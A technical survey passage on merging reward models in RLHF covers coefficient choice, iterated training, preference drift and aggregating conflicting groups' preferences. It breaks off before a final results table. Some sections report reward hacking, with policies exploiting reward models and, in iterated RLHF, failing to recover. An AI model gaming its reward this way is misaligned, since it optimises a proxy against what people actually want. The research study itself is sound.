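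When sources conflict, the chosen coefficients depend largely on the make-up of the validation set. If 90% of the comparisons come from source A, the search will favour A, so it only appears to be a neutral, technical way to choose the coefficients.

Another method, AdaMerging, needs no labels. Chen and Kwok describe it as choosing the coefficients that make a merged classifier's predictions most confident, since confident classifiers tend to be accurate. This seems a poor fit for reward models. When people are evenly split between two responses, the correct prediction is a 50% chance that either is preferred, and maximizing confidence would push the prediction away from 50%.

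### Inferring the coefficients from a user's choices

Users may find it hard to state how much they value brevity over completeness, but they can say which of two answers they prefer. In *The Missing Coefficients*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) use such choices to set the coefficients. Their method, Bayesian pairwise merging, combines policies rather than reward models.

They first train a library of policies, one per reward. For summaries of radiology reports, there were 29. A user then compares pairs of outputs. For each pair, the method scores both outputs on every reward, standardises the scores and subtracts those of the second output from those of the first. Dividing by the largest difference, ignoring signs, gives a list of numbers $d$ between −1 and 1. The user's unknown weights $w$ are at least zero and sum to 1, and the probability of choosing the first output is

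$$P(\text{first}) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{w \cdot d}{\tau}\right),$$

where a smaller $\tau$ means that the user follows the weights more consistently.

Suppose there are two rewards, for brevity and completeness, and the first output is briefer but less complete, with $d = (1, -0.5)$. If $\tau$ is 0.5, a user with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 chooses the first output 75% of the time, and a user with weights of 0.3 and 0.7 chooses it 48% of the time. When someone chooses it, the odds of the first pair of weights over the second are multiplied by about 1.6.

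The method starts from a prior that treats all rewards alike and updates it in this way for every possible set of weights and every choice. It then uses the average of the resulting distribution as the coefficients, which are equal before any choices are made.

The table shows how often the merged policy won after 100 choices per user, excluding ties. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a policy on the comparisons, without a reward model.

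| Opponent | Radiology summaries | Image captions | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge with equal shares | 91.7% | 77.1% | 64.3% |
| Merge with maximum-likelihood coefficients | 28.4% | 44.7% | 43.4% |
| Separate DPO policy for each user | 37.9% | 7.9% | 36.1% |

Even ten choices were enough to beat equal shares on all three tasks. But the users preferred the outputs of the maximum-likelihood fit, which uses the same formula without the prior. The prior pulls the coefficients toward equal shares, presumably too strongly here. Training a policy for each user also worked better, but took much more compute.

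In return, the Bayesian coefficients varied less between samples of choices, and the method also provides estimates of their uncertainty. In simulations that satisfied its assumptions, its 90% intervals contained the true values 88.9% of the time after ten choices. Intervals based on the prior alone had similar coverage and width, so ten choices seem to provide little information about the exact weights.

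A language model simulated the users, playing each persona to make the choices and later judge the results. The only human test involved one of the researchers. In a further experiment, closer to combining reward models, the researchers summed the rewards using the inferred weights and trained new policies on the totals. For the two personas tested, these policies beat ones trained with equal weights.

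### Merging models or mixing data

A developer with access to all the data can train on everything at once instead of merging. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, compared the two approaches on ten preference datasets covering helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. They trained policies with DPO, either on a mixture of the datasets or separately on five kinds of data before merging. The table gives the relative improvement over the starting model, averaged across the three qualities.

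| | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing by rules of thumb | 3.9% | 0.2% |
| Best mixing method | 10.2% | 1.5% |
| Plain weight averaging | 7.4% | 0.0% |
| TIES | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Best existing merging method | 13.0% | 2.5% |
| The paper's own merging method | 15.0% | 3.4% |

The researchers conclude that merging is better than mixing data, but only the more elaborate merging methods beat the best data mixture. Plain averaging and TIES lost to it on both models. The researchers also tried about four times as many merging methods as mixing methods, which gave merging more chances to produce a high score. Most of the 15% improvement on Llama came from one refusal benchmark, where the score rose from 27 to 69. Helpfulness improved by only 1.4%.

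Mixing also has problems when the rewards differ in kind. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026), which describes building a language model for a company's internal use, reports that joint reinforcement learning on several domains consistently made the model worse at following instructions. The model improved on the other rewards but followed the exact constraints in a prompt less strictly. The developers trained three experts separately and merged them.

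Both comparisons involved policies, so they are only indirect evidence about reward models. A developer who is allowed to pool the preference data can use the cross-evaluation table described earlier to compare a merged reward model directly with one trained on the pooled data.

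## Updating a merged reward model as preferences change

Ramé and colleagues suggested that weight averaging could support "iterative and evolving preferences", a phrase that covers two problems. In the first, the policy has changed and produces new kinds of answers, so the developer needs new comparisons even though people still want the same things. In the second, people have changed their minds, and some of the old comparisons are now wrong. Researchers have tested merged reward models on the first problem, but apparently not on the second.

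### New answers, same preferences

Training moves the policy toward answers unlike those the reward model was trained on, so developers often repeat the cycle. They generate new answers with the current policy, have people compare them, train a new reward model on the comparisons, and use that model to train the policy further.

Reward models from successive rounds can differ even if nobody's preferences have changed. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) compares a reward model's scores to Elo ratings in chess, which depend on the opponents a player has faced. An answer that beats most of the weak answers in round 1 may lose to most of the better answers in round 4.

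Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested several ways of carrying information from one round to the next. They ran four rounds with a policy of 410 million parameters. In each round the policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions from AlpacaFarm, a dataset for simulating human feedback, and a gold reward model of 7 billion parameters chose between them. Reward models of 70 million parameters, or 160 million in a second set of runs, learned from these labels. The policy then trained for 6,000 steps of PPO with a very small KL penalty. By round 4, the options were:

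| Method | What the policy trains on in round 4 |
|---|---|
| Pooling | One model trained on all 4,000 comparisons |
| Sampling | One model trained on 1,000 comparisons drawn equally from the four rounds |
| Latest model | One model trained on the 1,000 comparisons from round 4 |
| Score averaging | The mean score of the four rounds' models |
| Minimum | The lowest score from the four rounds' models |
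| Weight averaging | One model with the average weights of the four rounds' models |

Repeating the cycle greatly improved the results. After one round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence passed about 200. After four rounds, it stayed positive at that divergence, whether the developer pooled all the comparisons, sampled from them or used only the latest ones. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some reward hacking remained after the fourth.

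Pooling did best, most clearly at KL divergences between 50 and 200. With the smaller reward models, neither score averaging nor weight averaging clearly beat the latest model alone, and the two differed only at intermediate KL divergences. Score averaging and the minimum improved the most with the larger reward models and came close to pooling by round 4. Wolf and colleagues report these results as curves, so the differences are hard to quantify exactly.

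Pooling likely did better partly because its reward model learned from 4,000 comparisons at once, while each model in the averages saw only 1,000. If a pattern takes 2,000 comparisons to learn, none of the four separate models will have learned it, and averaging them can't add it. But pooling requires more training. Over four rounds, it processes 10,000 comparisons per pass through the data (1,000, then 2,000, and so on), compared with 4,000 for separate models.

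The experiment may also understate how well weight averaging can work. Each reward model started with a randomly initialised scoring layer, whereas Ramé and colleagues fitted that layer first and gave every model the same one. If the random layers differed between rounds, their average would have been a poor match for the merged network. The models were also tiny, and Yadav and colleagues found that merging works better in large ones. The paper's formula for the minimum does not correct for offsets between the models' scores, which can change the ranking it produces.

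Restarting the policy from the original fine-tuned model each round was the most reliable choice. When the policy continued from where it had finished the previous round, it could not recover from earlier reward hacking, and its average gold score never rose above zero in rounds 3 and 4. A new reward model, merged or not, may therefore fail to fix a policy that has already learned to exploit the old one.

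Such rounds of retraining may never converge. Wolf and colleagues call a reward model stable if retraining it on answers from the policy it produced would give the same reward model. Known theorems guarantee steady convergence to a stable reward model only if small changes in the reward model cause small changes in the policy's answers, and reinforcement learning doesn't ensure that.

The gold reward model never changed, so the simulated people had the same preferences in round 4 as in round 1. Every old comparison was still valid, which favours pooling. These results are therefore good evidence about new answers but not about preference drift.

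### Merging policies between rounds

Fu and Xue (2026) tested merging across rounds of DPO in *TPMM-DPO*. DPO holds the policy close to a reference model, and developers who repeat it usually use the previous round's policy as the next reference. Errors in one round can then carry over into the next. Fu and Xue instead used a merge of all the policies so far as the reference, with coefficients learned from the preference data.

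They ran three rounds with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and deliberately flipped 10% of the labels. The table shows how often each round's policy beat the starting model, as judged by GPT-4.1-nano.

| Reference model for the next round | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest policy | 56.8% | 61.5% | 59.7% |
| Equal average of all policies | 56.8% | 62.4% | 63.7% |
| Merge with learned coefficients | 56.8% | 62.9% | 68.4% |

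The learned coefficients worked well only with a bonus for spreading them across several policies. Without it, they tended to concentrate on a single policy, and the final win rate was 63.0%. A very large bonus made them nearly equal and gave 64.8%. The experiment merged policies, not reward models. Before the flips, the labels for round 1 came from people, and those for rounds 2 and 3 came from one fixed reward model. The results support merging as protection against noise that builds up over rounds.

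### When people change their minds

People's standards can shift within minutes. In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) studied ratings from 50 people who each watched a program learn three simple games, for five to ten minutes per game. The same person often rated similar behaviour very differently at different times. Ji and Chen think that people reward exploration early on and later expect results, which is a change in standards more than in goals. To deal with this, they compared only moments from the same five-second window.

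They then trained a separate reward model for each person and had all 50 models vote on pairs of clips. In two of the three games, a reward model trained on the votes produced better play than one trained on pooled data. In Wolf and colleagues' experiment, a single judge with fixed preferences had supplied every label, which gave pooling an advantage it lacked here.

Over longer periods, people's goals also change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) argues that reward functions learned from the same person at two times will differ if the times are far enough apart, and gives an 80-year gap as an extreme example. *Controllable AI* (2026) points out that a KL penalty limits how far the policy moves but can't correct an outdated reward.

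The most direct remedy is to give old comparisons less weight in training. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, do this with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. If $t_i$ is the time of comparison $i$ and $T$ is the present, the loss for a reward model is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_i \gamma^{\,T-t_i-1}\,\log\sigma\big(r(x_i,y_i^+) - r(x_i,y_i^-)\big).$$

With $\gamma = 0.95$, the newest comparisons have a weight of 1, those from ten steps earlier about 0.6, and those from fifty steps earlier about 0.08. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the loss approaches the ordinary unweighted loss.

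Their experiments apply the same weights to DPO, and they call the result non-stationary DPO. It replaces each score with a measure of how much more likely the policy $\pi$ is to write the answer than the reference model is:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NS}} = -\sum_i \gamma^{\,T-t_i-1}\,\log\sigma\!\left(\tau\log\frac{\pi(y_i^+\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i^+\mid x_i)} - \tau\log\frac{\pi(y_i^-\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i^-\mid x_i)}\right).$$

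A larger $\tau$ keeps the policy closer to the reference.

To simulate a sudden change, Son and colleagues spread comparisons over 100 time steps. One reward model labelled the comparisons before a chosen step, and another labelled the rest, including the test set. When preferences changed at step 81, four fifths of the training data reflected the old preferences. A discount factor of 0.95 raises the new data's share of the total weight from 20% to about 65%. Even when the two labelling models disagreed on every comparison, non-stationary DPO predicted more than half of the new preferences correctly, while ordinary DPO learned the old ones. Non-stationary DPO led by up to 20 percentage points across the tests of sudden change. When the labelling models disagreed on 70% of comparisons or fewer, the two methods did about equally well on this dataset.

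Another test used survey answers that gradually moved from American opinions to German, Japanese or Brazilian ones. Non-stationary DPO got more than 60% of the final preferences right, compared with around 55% for ordinary DPO. Adding the date to each prompt barely helped. In a third dataset, labels moved gradually from favouring helpfulness to favouring safety, and discounting older data improved accuracy by more than 10 percentage points.

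All of this drift was artificial, and in the helpfulness and safety tests the researchers calculated $\gamma$ from the date of the change, which a developer usually wouldn't know. But the exact value may not matter much. In a small synthetic problem, every value they tried between 0.5 and 0.97 gave more than 80% accuracy. A sliding window, which drops all data older than a cut-off, was more sensitive to its setting and worked best when it covered only the 33 or so steps since preferences had settled.

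Their theoretical guarantee is weaker than the usual ones for fixed preferences. For a given amount of drift, halving the bound on the policy's shortfall takes 16 times as much data, compared with four times in the standard results.

In the survey experiment, the "old" preferences belong to Americans and the "new" ones to people in another country, but discounting treats them as if one population had changed its mind. If a developer collected one group's comparisons in 2024 and another's in 2026, discounting older comparisons would also discount the first group's preferences. Checking for preference drift therefore requires knowing who gave the labels as well as when they gave them.

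Another drawback of discounting by age is that it forgets everything at the same rate. Someone who used to want short answers and now wants long ones presumably still wants them to be correct. *PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) uses a small reward model that forgets more selectively. The model learns from users' ratings to choose among the responses of 21 language models, and it tracks how much evidence it has about each combination of features. When a prediction for a user is worse than usual, it increases its uncertainty estimate for only the features involved in that prediction. It then tries responses that could reveal the new preference.

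In tests on PRISM, a dataset of ratings from 1,500 people, with simulated preference drift, selective forgetting beat sliding windows and discounting by 3 to 10 points. Models that received no updates scored 0.480, worse than choosing responses at random (0.537). The method updates one reward model and involves no merging. Adjusting a merging coefficient is less selective because the coefficient applies to a whole model. Lowering it to remove an outdated preference for short answers also weakens whatever else that model learned.

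### How long an average takes to catch up

Suppose a developer trains one reward model per round. In rounds 1 to 4, each model scores a detailed answer one point above a brief one. People then change their minds, and every later model scores the brief answer one point higher. The developer could average all the models equally or keep a running average,

$$\bar\phi_k = (1-\alpha)\,\bar\phi_{k-1} + \alpha\,\phi_k,$$

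where $\phi_k$ is the model from round $k$ and $\alpha$ is its coefficient. The table shows how far each method scores the detailed answer above the brief one.

| Round | Newest model alone | Equal average | Running average, $\alpha=0.3$ | Running average, $\alpha=0.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | −1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | −0.20 |
| 6 | −1 | 0.33 | −0.02 | −0.68 |
| 7 | −1 | 0.14 | −0.31 | −0.87 |
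| 8 | −1 | 0 | −0.52 | −0.95 |
| 9 | −1 | −0.11 | −0.66 | −0.98 |

The equal average still favours the detailed answer in round 7, ties in round 8 and reverses in round 9. Its lag grows with the number of rounds before the change, so after 20 rounds of the old preference it would need 20 rounds of the new one to tie. The running average with $\alpha=0.6$ reverses at once, as would one with any $\alpha$ above 0.5.

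That speed is a fault if the new labels are wrong. If nobody had changed their mind and round 5 just had a bad batch of labels, its row would look the same, and the average with $\alpha=0.6$ would reverse a preference that people still hold. With $\alpha=0.3$, the detailed answer would keep its lead.

The same trade-off applies to ordinary errors. If each round's model has an independent error with variance 1, the variance of the running average's error approaches $\alpha/(2-\alpha)$. For $\alpha=0.6$ that is 0.43, about the same as averaging 2.3 models equally. For $\alpha=0.3$ it is 0.18, about the same as averaging 5.7. *ARF-RLHF* (2025) describes a similar trade-off for scorers that learn from users' feedback in conversation. Fixed scorers are stable but go out of date, while dynamic ones can become unstable.

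The figures in the table hold for score averaging. They also hold for weight averaging in the simplified two-layer model described earlier, since every reward model uses the feature and only its sign changes. The methods would differ if people started to care about something new, because weight averaging can shrink the coefficient of a criterion that only the newest model has learned, just as it can for a minority's criterion. It can also shrink the coefficient of a criterion that only the newest model lacks. If four of five models have learned a criterion, score averaging gives it a coefficient of 0.8 and weight averaging as little as 0.64. In the worst case, weight averaging therefore adopts new criteria more slowly than score averaging and drops abandoned ones faster. This is inferred from the simplified model, and nobody seems to have measured it.

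A developer who has kept all the separate models can respond to a known change by dropping rounds 1 to 4, which gives −1 immediately in round 5. The policy needs retraining, but the reward models don't. This is an advantage over pooling, where removing old data means retraining the reward model. A running average needs only one stored model, but the developer can't later remove an individual round from it.

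### When forgetting is useful

The evidence that weight averaging limits forgetting came from tasks where the old knowledge stayed correct, and even on such tasks averaging doesn't always help. In *Tunable MAGMAX*, Hiroshima, Uchida and Shirakawa (2026) trained a large pre-trained image model on 100 categories in 20 stages and tested it on mixtures of categories from two or three stages. Ordinary sequential training reached 77% accuracy, and averaging the models from all the stages reached 76%. On a second dataset, split into five stages, both reached 84%. Perhaps a large pre-trained model forgets so little in this setting that averaging has little to fix.

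The paper's own method did better on the first dataset, with accuracy of up to 81%. It takes the change to each parameter from a single stage, and the developer decides how many parameters each stage supplies. Assigning more parameters to early stages improved accuracy on the first dataset, while assigning more to late stages generally improved accuracy on the last. The shares therefore control a trade-off between accuracy on old and new data, much like the coefficient in a running average.

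Preference training also leaves much of a model's earlier learning in place, even without averaging. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) trained a policy with DPO on harmlessness and then on helpfulness. The second stage reduced the margin by which the policy favoured harmless answers from 0.925 to 0.707, and raised the policy's accuracy on helpfulness comparisons from 38.1% to 57.8%. This result would mostly suit a developer who wants to keep the first preference, but removing that preference would take more than training on new data.

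Other methods protect old preferences more deliberately. *HPSv3++* (2026) updates a reward model for generated images to judge images from newer generators. It adjusts each training update to interfere as little as possible with what the model learned from the old data. This makes sense when the new images extend the old dataset's coverage, but if viewers' tastes had changed, this method would preserve outdated preferences.

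Robustness to label noise is easily confused with slow adaptation to new preferences, as one of Fu and Xue's tests shows. They flipped 70% of the labels, so most comparisons favoured the answer originally marked as worse. With ordinary repeated DPO, the policy shifted towards these labels, and its win rate against the starting model fell from 49.2% in round 1 to 42.8% in round 3. With merged reference models, it fell only to 46.4%. Fu and Xue count this as robustness to noise, which is fair because the flips were errors. But if people had really reversed their preferences, the same results would mean that merging had slowed the policy's adaptation.

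### Adapting from examples in the prompt

*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) proposes a reward model that adapts to a person's preferences without retraining. The model's prompt contains a few of the person's earlier comparisons and a new pair of answers, and the model predicts which answer the person will choose. If preferences change, a developer could replace the old comparisons with recent ones.

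They first show that a simplified one-layer transformer can't do this properly from comparisons alone. In their setup, the features of two answers differ by a vector $\tilde\phi$ and a person weighs the features by $\theta$, so the reward gap is $\tilde\phi^\top\theta$. The transformer codes each choice as a label of +1 or −1, multiplies it by the corresponding $\tilde\phi$, averages over the examples and applies a fixed linear map. But the average label doesn't grow in proportion to the gap. With a gap of 1, people pick the better answer 73% of the time, so the average label is 0.46. With a gap of 3, the average label is 0.91, only about twice as large. No single linear map can correct this for every person, so some predictions stay biased however many examples the prompt contains.

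Response times can correct it, because people decide faster when they have a strong preference. In the model of decision-making that Sun and colleagues use, the average label $\mathbb{E}[z]$ and the average response time $\mathbb{E}[t]$ satisfy

$$\tilde\phi^\top\theta = \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[z]}{\mathbb{E}[t]}.$$

For a gap of 1, the average time is 0.23 in the model's units, and half of 0.46/0.23 is 1. For a gap of 3, the average time is 0.15, and half of 0.91/0.15 is about 3.

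In a simulation with people unlike those in the training data, adding response times raised the accuracy of GPT-2, a small language model, from 69.4% to 87.5%. For people like those in the training data, accuracy fell slightly, from 92.5% to 90.5%. Another test used real choices between foods by 42 participants. Given 16 examples from people left out of training, the model predicted 70.5% of choices correctly with response times and 63.1% without.

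Sun and colleagues' proof that adaptation from comparisons alone is impossible covers only the simplified transformer, though they state the claim more broadly. Ordinary Bradley-Terry training can recover $\theta$ from enough varied comparisons, so the labels contain the necessary information. Response times may also be hard to use for long answers, because people spend much of that time reading. The experiments tested adaptation to new people, not to the same people at a later date. A prompt with the 16 latest comparisons would act as a short sliding window, which adapts to drift quickly but is sensitive to a few odd choices.

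### Choosing how to update

There doesn't seem to be a published test of merged reward models under preference drift. Researchers could run one fairly easily by combining two of the experiments above. They could repeat Wolf and colleagues' four rounds but switch to a different gold reward model after the second round, as Son and colleagues switched labelling models. They could then compare pooling, discounted pooling, the latest model and several averages by their scores on the new gold model. Until someone does this, developers have to rely on indirect evidence and their own measurements.

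A developer can first check whether preferences have changed by asking people to judge old comparisons again. The comparisons should use the original answers, because if the current policy writes new ones, a difference in choices could come from the answers. The labellers should come from the same population as before. Some labels will change even if preferences don't, so the developer also needs to repeat comparisons after a short interval as a baseline. If 68% of choices match the originals after three days and 60% after a year, with 1,000 repeats each, the eight-point drop is well outside the margin of error of about four points.

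It also helps to break the results down by subject and by the date of the original label. The pattern suggests what to do:

| New labels on old comparisons | Likely situation | Update |
|---|---|---|
| Match the old ones about as often as short-term repeats do | People want the same things | Pool all rounds, or merge the models if the labels can't be shared |
| Differ on some subjects only | Partial drift | Relabel or discard those comparisons and retrain on the rest |
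| Differ more the older the original label | Gradual drift | Discount old data, or use a running average |
| Differ mostly for labels before a certain date | Sudden drift | Discard older data or models |

Partial drift, where only some preferences change, is probably common, and merging is the worst way to handle it. A developer can delete outdated comparisons about length from a dataset and keep the ones about accuracy, but can't separate the two in a finished reward model by changing its coefficient. If the new data is scarce or misses subjects that the old data covered, discounting or relabelling the old comparisons is safer than discarding everything before a certain date.

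To set $\gamma$ or $\alpha$, the developer can try several values and compare the resulting models' accuracy on held-out comparisons with recent labels. These should include old comparisons that have been relabeled, so that the test also covers subjects that rarely come up in the latest round. Accuracy on the original labels is misleading after preferences change, because a model scores higher for keeping preferences that people have given up.

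## What an average of conflicting preferences represents

When groups want opposite things, any combined ranking of answers goes against somebody's wishes. Which groups it goes against depends on both the rule for combining preferences and the coefficients. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which three equally large groups score summaries of different lengths. The last two rows of the table show the average and the lowest score for each length.

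| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Group B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Group C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward | 4/3 | 1 | 4/3 |
| Reward of the worst-off group | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Group A strongly favours long summaries, group B strongly favours short ones, and group C slightly favours medium ones. Averaging the three groups' preferences puts medium summaries last. A rule that protects the worst-off group puts them first, and so does a reward model trained on the pooled comparisons, though for a different reason.

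### Pooling and the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a reward model trained on anonymous pooled comparisons ranks answers by a voting rule called Borda count. An answer's Borda count here is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of work that applies voting theory to language models, give a short proof. Fix a prompt, and let $P(y \succ z)$ be the share of people who prefer answer $y$ to answer $z$. Training adjusts the score $r(y)$ until the upward and downward pushes from all its comparisons cancel. At that point,

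$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[\sigma(r(y)-r(z))\big] = \mathbb{E}_z\big[P(y \succ z)\big],$$

where the average runs over the alternatives $z$ in the data. The right-hand side is the Borda count of $y$. For the left-hand side, define $f(t) = \mathbb{E}_z[\sigma(t-r(z))]$. This function is the same for every answer, and it rises with $t$. Since $f(r(y))$ equals the Borda count of $y$, an answer with a higher Borda count must have a higher score.

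With only two answers, training can reproduce the win rate exactly. With more answers and conflicting groups, it may be able to match only each answer's average win rate. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to a 1929 paper by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo on ranking players in tournaments.

In the summary example, suppose each group's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. Medium beats short 73% of the time in groups A and C but only 5% of the time in B, which averages to 50.3%. On average, medium also beats long 50.3% of the time, and short and long tie. If the three lengths are equally common and comparing an answer with itself counts as a tie, the Borda counts are about 0.499 for short, 0.502 for medium and 0.499 for long.

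Medium wins because the count compresses strong preferences. In a sum, B's three-point preference for short summaries over medium ones outweighs the one-point preferences of A and C. But in a count, B's 95% is only 45 percentage points above an even split, while A and C, at 73% each, are 23 points above it, for a total of 46. The reward model therefore scores medium 0.013 points above the others. With a KL penalty of strength 1, that would make a medium summary about 1% more likely relative to the others, but best-of-N sampling would pick a medium summary whenever the samples included one.

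Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example with higher stakes. A chatbot advises school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that mentioning the grant makes an answer one point worse for 80% of users and ten points better for the other 20%. The average user gains 1.2 points, but most comparisons favour answers that leave the grant out, so the reward model learns to score those answers higher.

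Giving less weight to strong preferences can also be a safeguard. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous. They show that the Borda count and the average reward give the same ranking when people's deviations from the average look like random noise with the same distribution for every answer. The two rankings can differ when some answers divide people more than others.

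The theorem assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can score each answer independently, but real reward models use the same parameters for every answer. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) prove that if the score has to be a weighted sum of fixed features, standard training can rank one answer above another even when everyone prefers the second, which the Borda count never does. It is therefore best to read the theorem as describing what pooling tends towards.

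### The effect of the sampled alternatives

A Borda count depends on which alternatives an answer faced. Shirali and colleagues show this with two equally large groups and three answers:

| | Answer X | Answer Y | Answer Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Group B | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average reward | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

Y has the highest average reward. It also has the highest Borda count if Z makes up 2% of the sampled answers and X and Y share the rest equally, but X has the highest count if Z makes up 4%. X beats Z in 57% of comparisons and Y beats Z in only 52%, so sampling Z more often raises X's count relative to Y's. Everyone's preferences are the same in both cases, and collecting more comparisons of the same kind wouldn't correct the result.

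To see how often this could happen with real opinions, Shirali and colleagues estimated rewards for the options in 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. Changing how often each option appeared could change the Borda ranking in 306 questions and the top choice in 136. In half of the 306, moving less than 23% of the sampling probability between options was enough to change the ranking. The researchers simulated the comparisons because survey respondents pick an option and don't compare pairs.

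Language models make the problem worse because they often write the same answer in several ways, and each paraphrase counts as a separate alternative. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers with many near neighbours, but someone still has to decide how similar two answers must be to count as neighbours.

### Why a weighted sum

Shirali and colleagues looked for rules that avoid this dependence. They considered rules that take only the groups' rewards for an answer and combine them into one number. Comparisons leave an unknown constant in each group's rewards, so they required the ranking to stay the same whatever those constants are. They prove that only a weighted sum, apart from an added constant, meets this requirement. (A rising function of a weighted sum, such as its exponential, also meets it but gives the same ranking.)

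A rule for combining the groups' rewards cannot depend on how well off each group is, because preferences don't reveal this. Suppose the rule treats a one-point gain for group A as fair compensation for a two-point loss for group B. Adding a constant to either group's rewards changes its apparent level but not its preferences, so the same exchange must be fair at every level. The rate of exchange between the groups is therefore fixed, which makes the rule a weighted sum.

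The proof also requires a wide enough range of answers and a rule that is continuous or never penalises an answer for a higher reward. Under these conditions, the proof rules out the minimum across groups and the product of the groups' rewards. It does not cover the Borda count, because that rule also uses the rewards of other answers and so depends on the sample.

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Shirali and colleagues consider it natural to weight everyone equally, but accept that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight. In the summary example, medium would come first only if group C had more than half the total weight.

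### What separate models can supply

Developers can't recover the average reward from anonymous comparisons, however many they collect. The table shows why, with two invented populations choosing between two answers:

| Population | Reward gap in favour of the first answer | Share choosing the first answer | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| United | 0.34 for everyone | 58.5% | 0.34 |
| Divided | 1 for 80% of people, −8 for the other 20% | 58.5% | −0.8 |

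Two populations can produce the same pooled preference data even though the first answer has the higher average reward in one and the lower in the other. Shirali and colleagues prove that no learning method can determine which answer has the higher average reward from such data without information about who gave the labels.

Training a separate model on each group avoids this problem. In the divided population, the larger group chooses the first answer 73% of the time, so its model learns a gap of 1. The smaller group chooses it 0.03% of the time, so its model learns a gap of −8. Averaging the two models' scores with coefficients of 0.8 and 0.2 gives −0.8, the correct average gap. This is probably the best theoretical argument for training separate reward models when groups disagree. It applies directly to score averaging, but applies to weight averaging only to the extent that the merged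 model reproduces the averaged scores.

The argument requires the people within each group to have similar preferences, because otherwise each model learns a Borda count of its group's preferences. Large reward gaps are also hard to measure. A gap of −8 produces about one contrary choice in 3,000 comparisons, so a few hundred comparisons aren't enough to distinguish it from a gap of −6.

Separate reward models make better use of the data than direct training methods such as DPO. Shirali and colleagues studied direct training when every group labels every comparison. They prove that, with more than three groups, a training loss of a standard form can reliably find the best policy for the average reward only if it ignores every comparison on which the groups disagree.

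They tested a loss of this kind, which learns only from unanimous choices, on three simulated groups that favoured long, short and medium-length conversations. A reward model trained this way agreed with the average reward on 93.9% of test comparisons, compared with 89.6% for one trained on anonymous labels. Pooling the labels without identifying the groups therefore still matched the average reward most of the time, despite strong disagreement. They recommend averaging separately trained reward models as more practical, but didn't test that in this experiment.

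### Can developers compare scores between people?

Averaging rewards treats one point as meaning the same for everyone, but the reward gap between two answers depends on how consistently people choose, so careless labelling shrinks it. Suppose a group prefers one answer 99% of the time, which gives a reward gap of 4.6. If its labellers pick at random on half the comparisons, the rate falls to 74.5% and the gap to about 1.1. The group would then lose three quarters of its influence on this question.

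The summary example depends heavily on this assumption. If the developer rescales each group's scores to run from 0 to 1, group C's mild preference becomes as strong as anyone's:

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Group B | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Group C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

Medium now has the highest average. Standardising the scores, which is sensible when reward models differ only in their units, also puts medium first. On the original scale, medium would also win if C preferred it by more than two points instead of one. Shirali and colleagues' conclusion that medium loses under averaging therefore holds only if the original scores use the same units for all three groups.

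Strength of preference does seem comparable between people in some cases. Most people would agree that a student who misses out on financial aid loses more than one who has to skip a paragraph. But that judgment depends on knowing what the aid is worth, which choices between answers don't show. Developers could ask people how much an answer matters to them, or use response times, though both methods have their own problems. Giving each group the same range of scores is also defensible as a rule of equal influence, but it doesn't measure how strongly each group feels.

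### Protecting the worst-off group

The other main proposals replace the average with a different aim. In the summary example, they choose as follows:

| Aim | Choice |
|---|---|
| Highest average reward | Short or long, which tie |
| Highest reward for the worst-off group | Medium |
| Majority support against every alternative | Medium |
| Shares in proportion to first choices | Each length a third of the time |

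Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, argue for protecting the worst-off group. They prove that a policy trained on a single reward model must fall short of what a group could have had. Their lower bound on the shortfall grows as the group's preferences become more distinctive and its share of the population shrinks. They propose instead to solve

$$\max_\pi \min_u \; \mathbb{E}\big[r_u(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{start}}),$$

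where $r_u$ is the reward model of group $u$.

If the groups are unknown, the method starts with several reward models and assigns each person to the one that best predicts their choices. It then retrains each model on the choices of the people assigned to it, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. During policy training, it finds the group that currently has the lowest average reward and updates the policy to raise that group's reward.

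One experiment used film reviews written by GPT-2. Of the simulated people, 80% wanted positive reviews and the rest wanted short ones. A policy trained on one pooled reward model wrote positive reviews that were too long, while the max-min policy wrote reviews that were both positive and short. This is a good result, but the groups weren't really in conflict, because the majority hardly cared about length.

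Larger tests used a 7-billion-parameter model and three pairs of simulated groups with different preferences. The table shows how often each policy beat the starting model, as judged by GPT-4 for the minority group in the unbalanced data.

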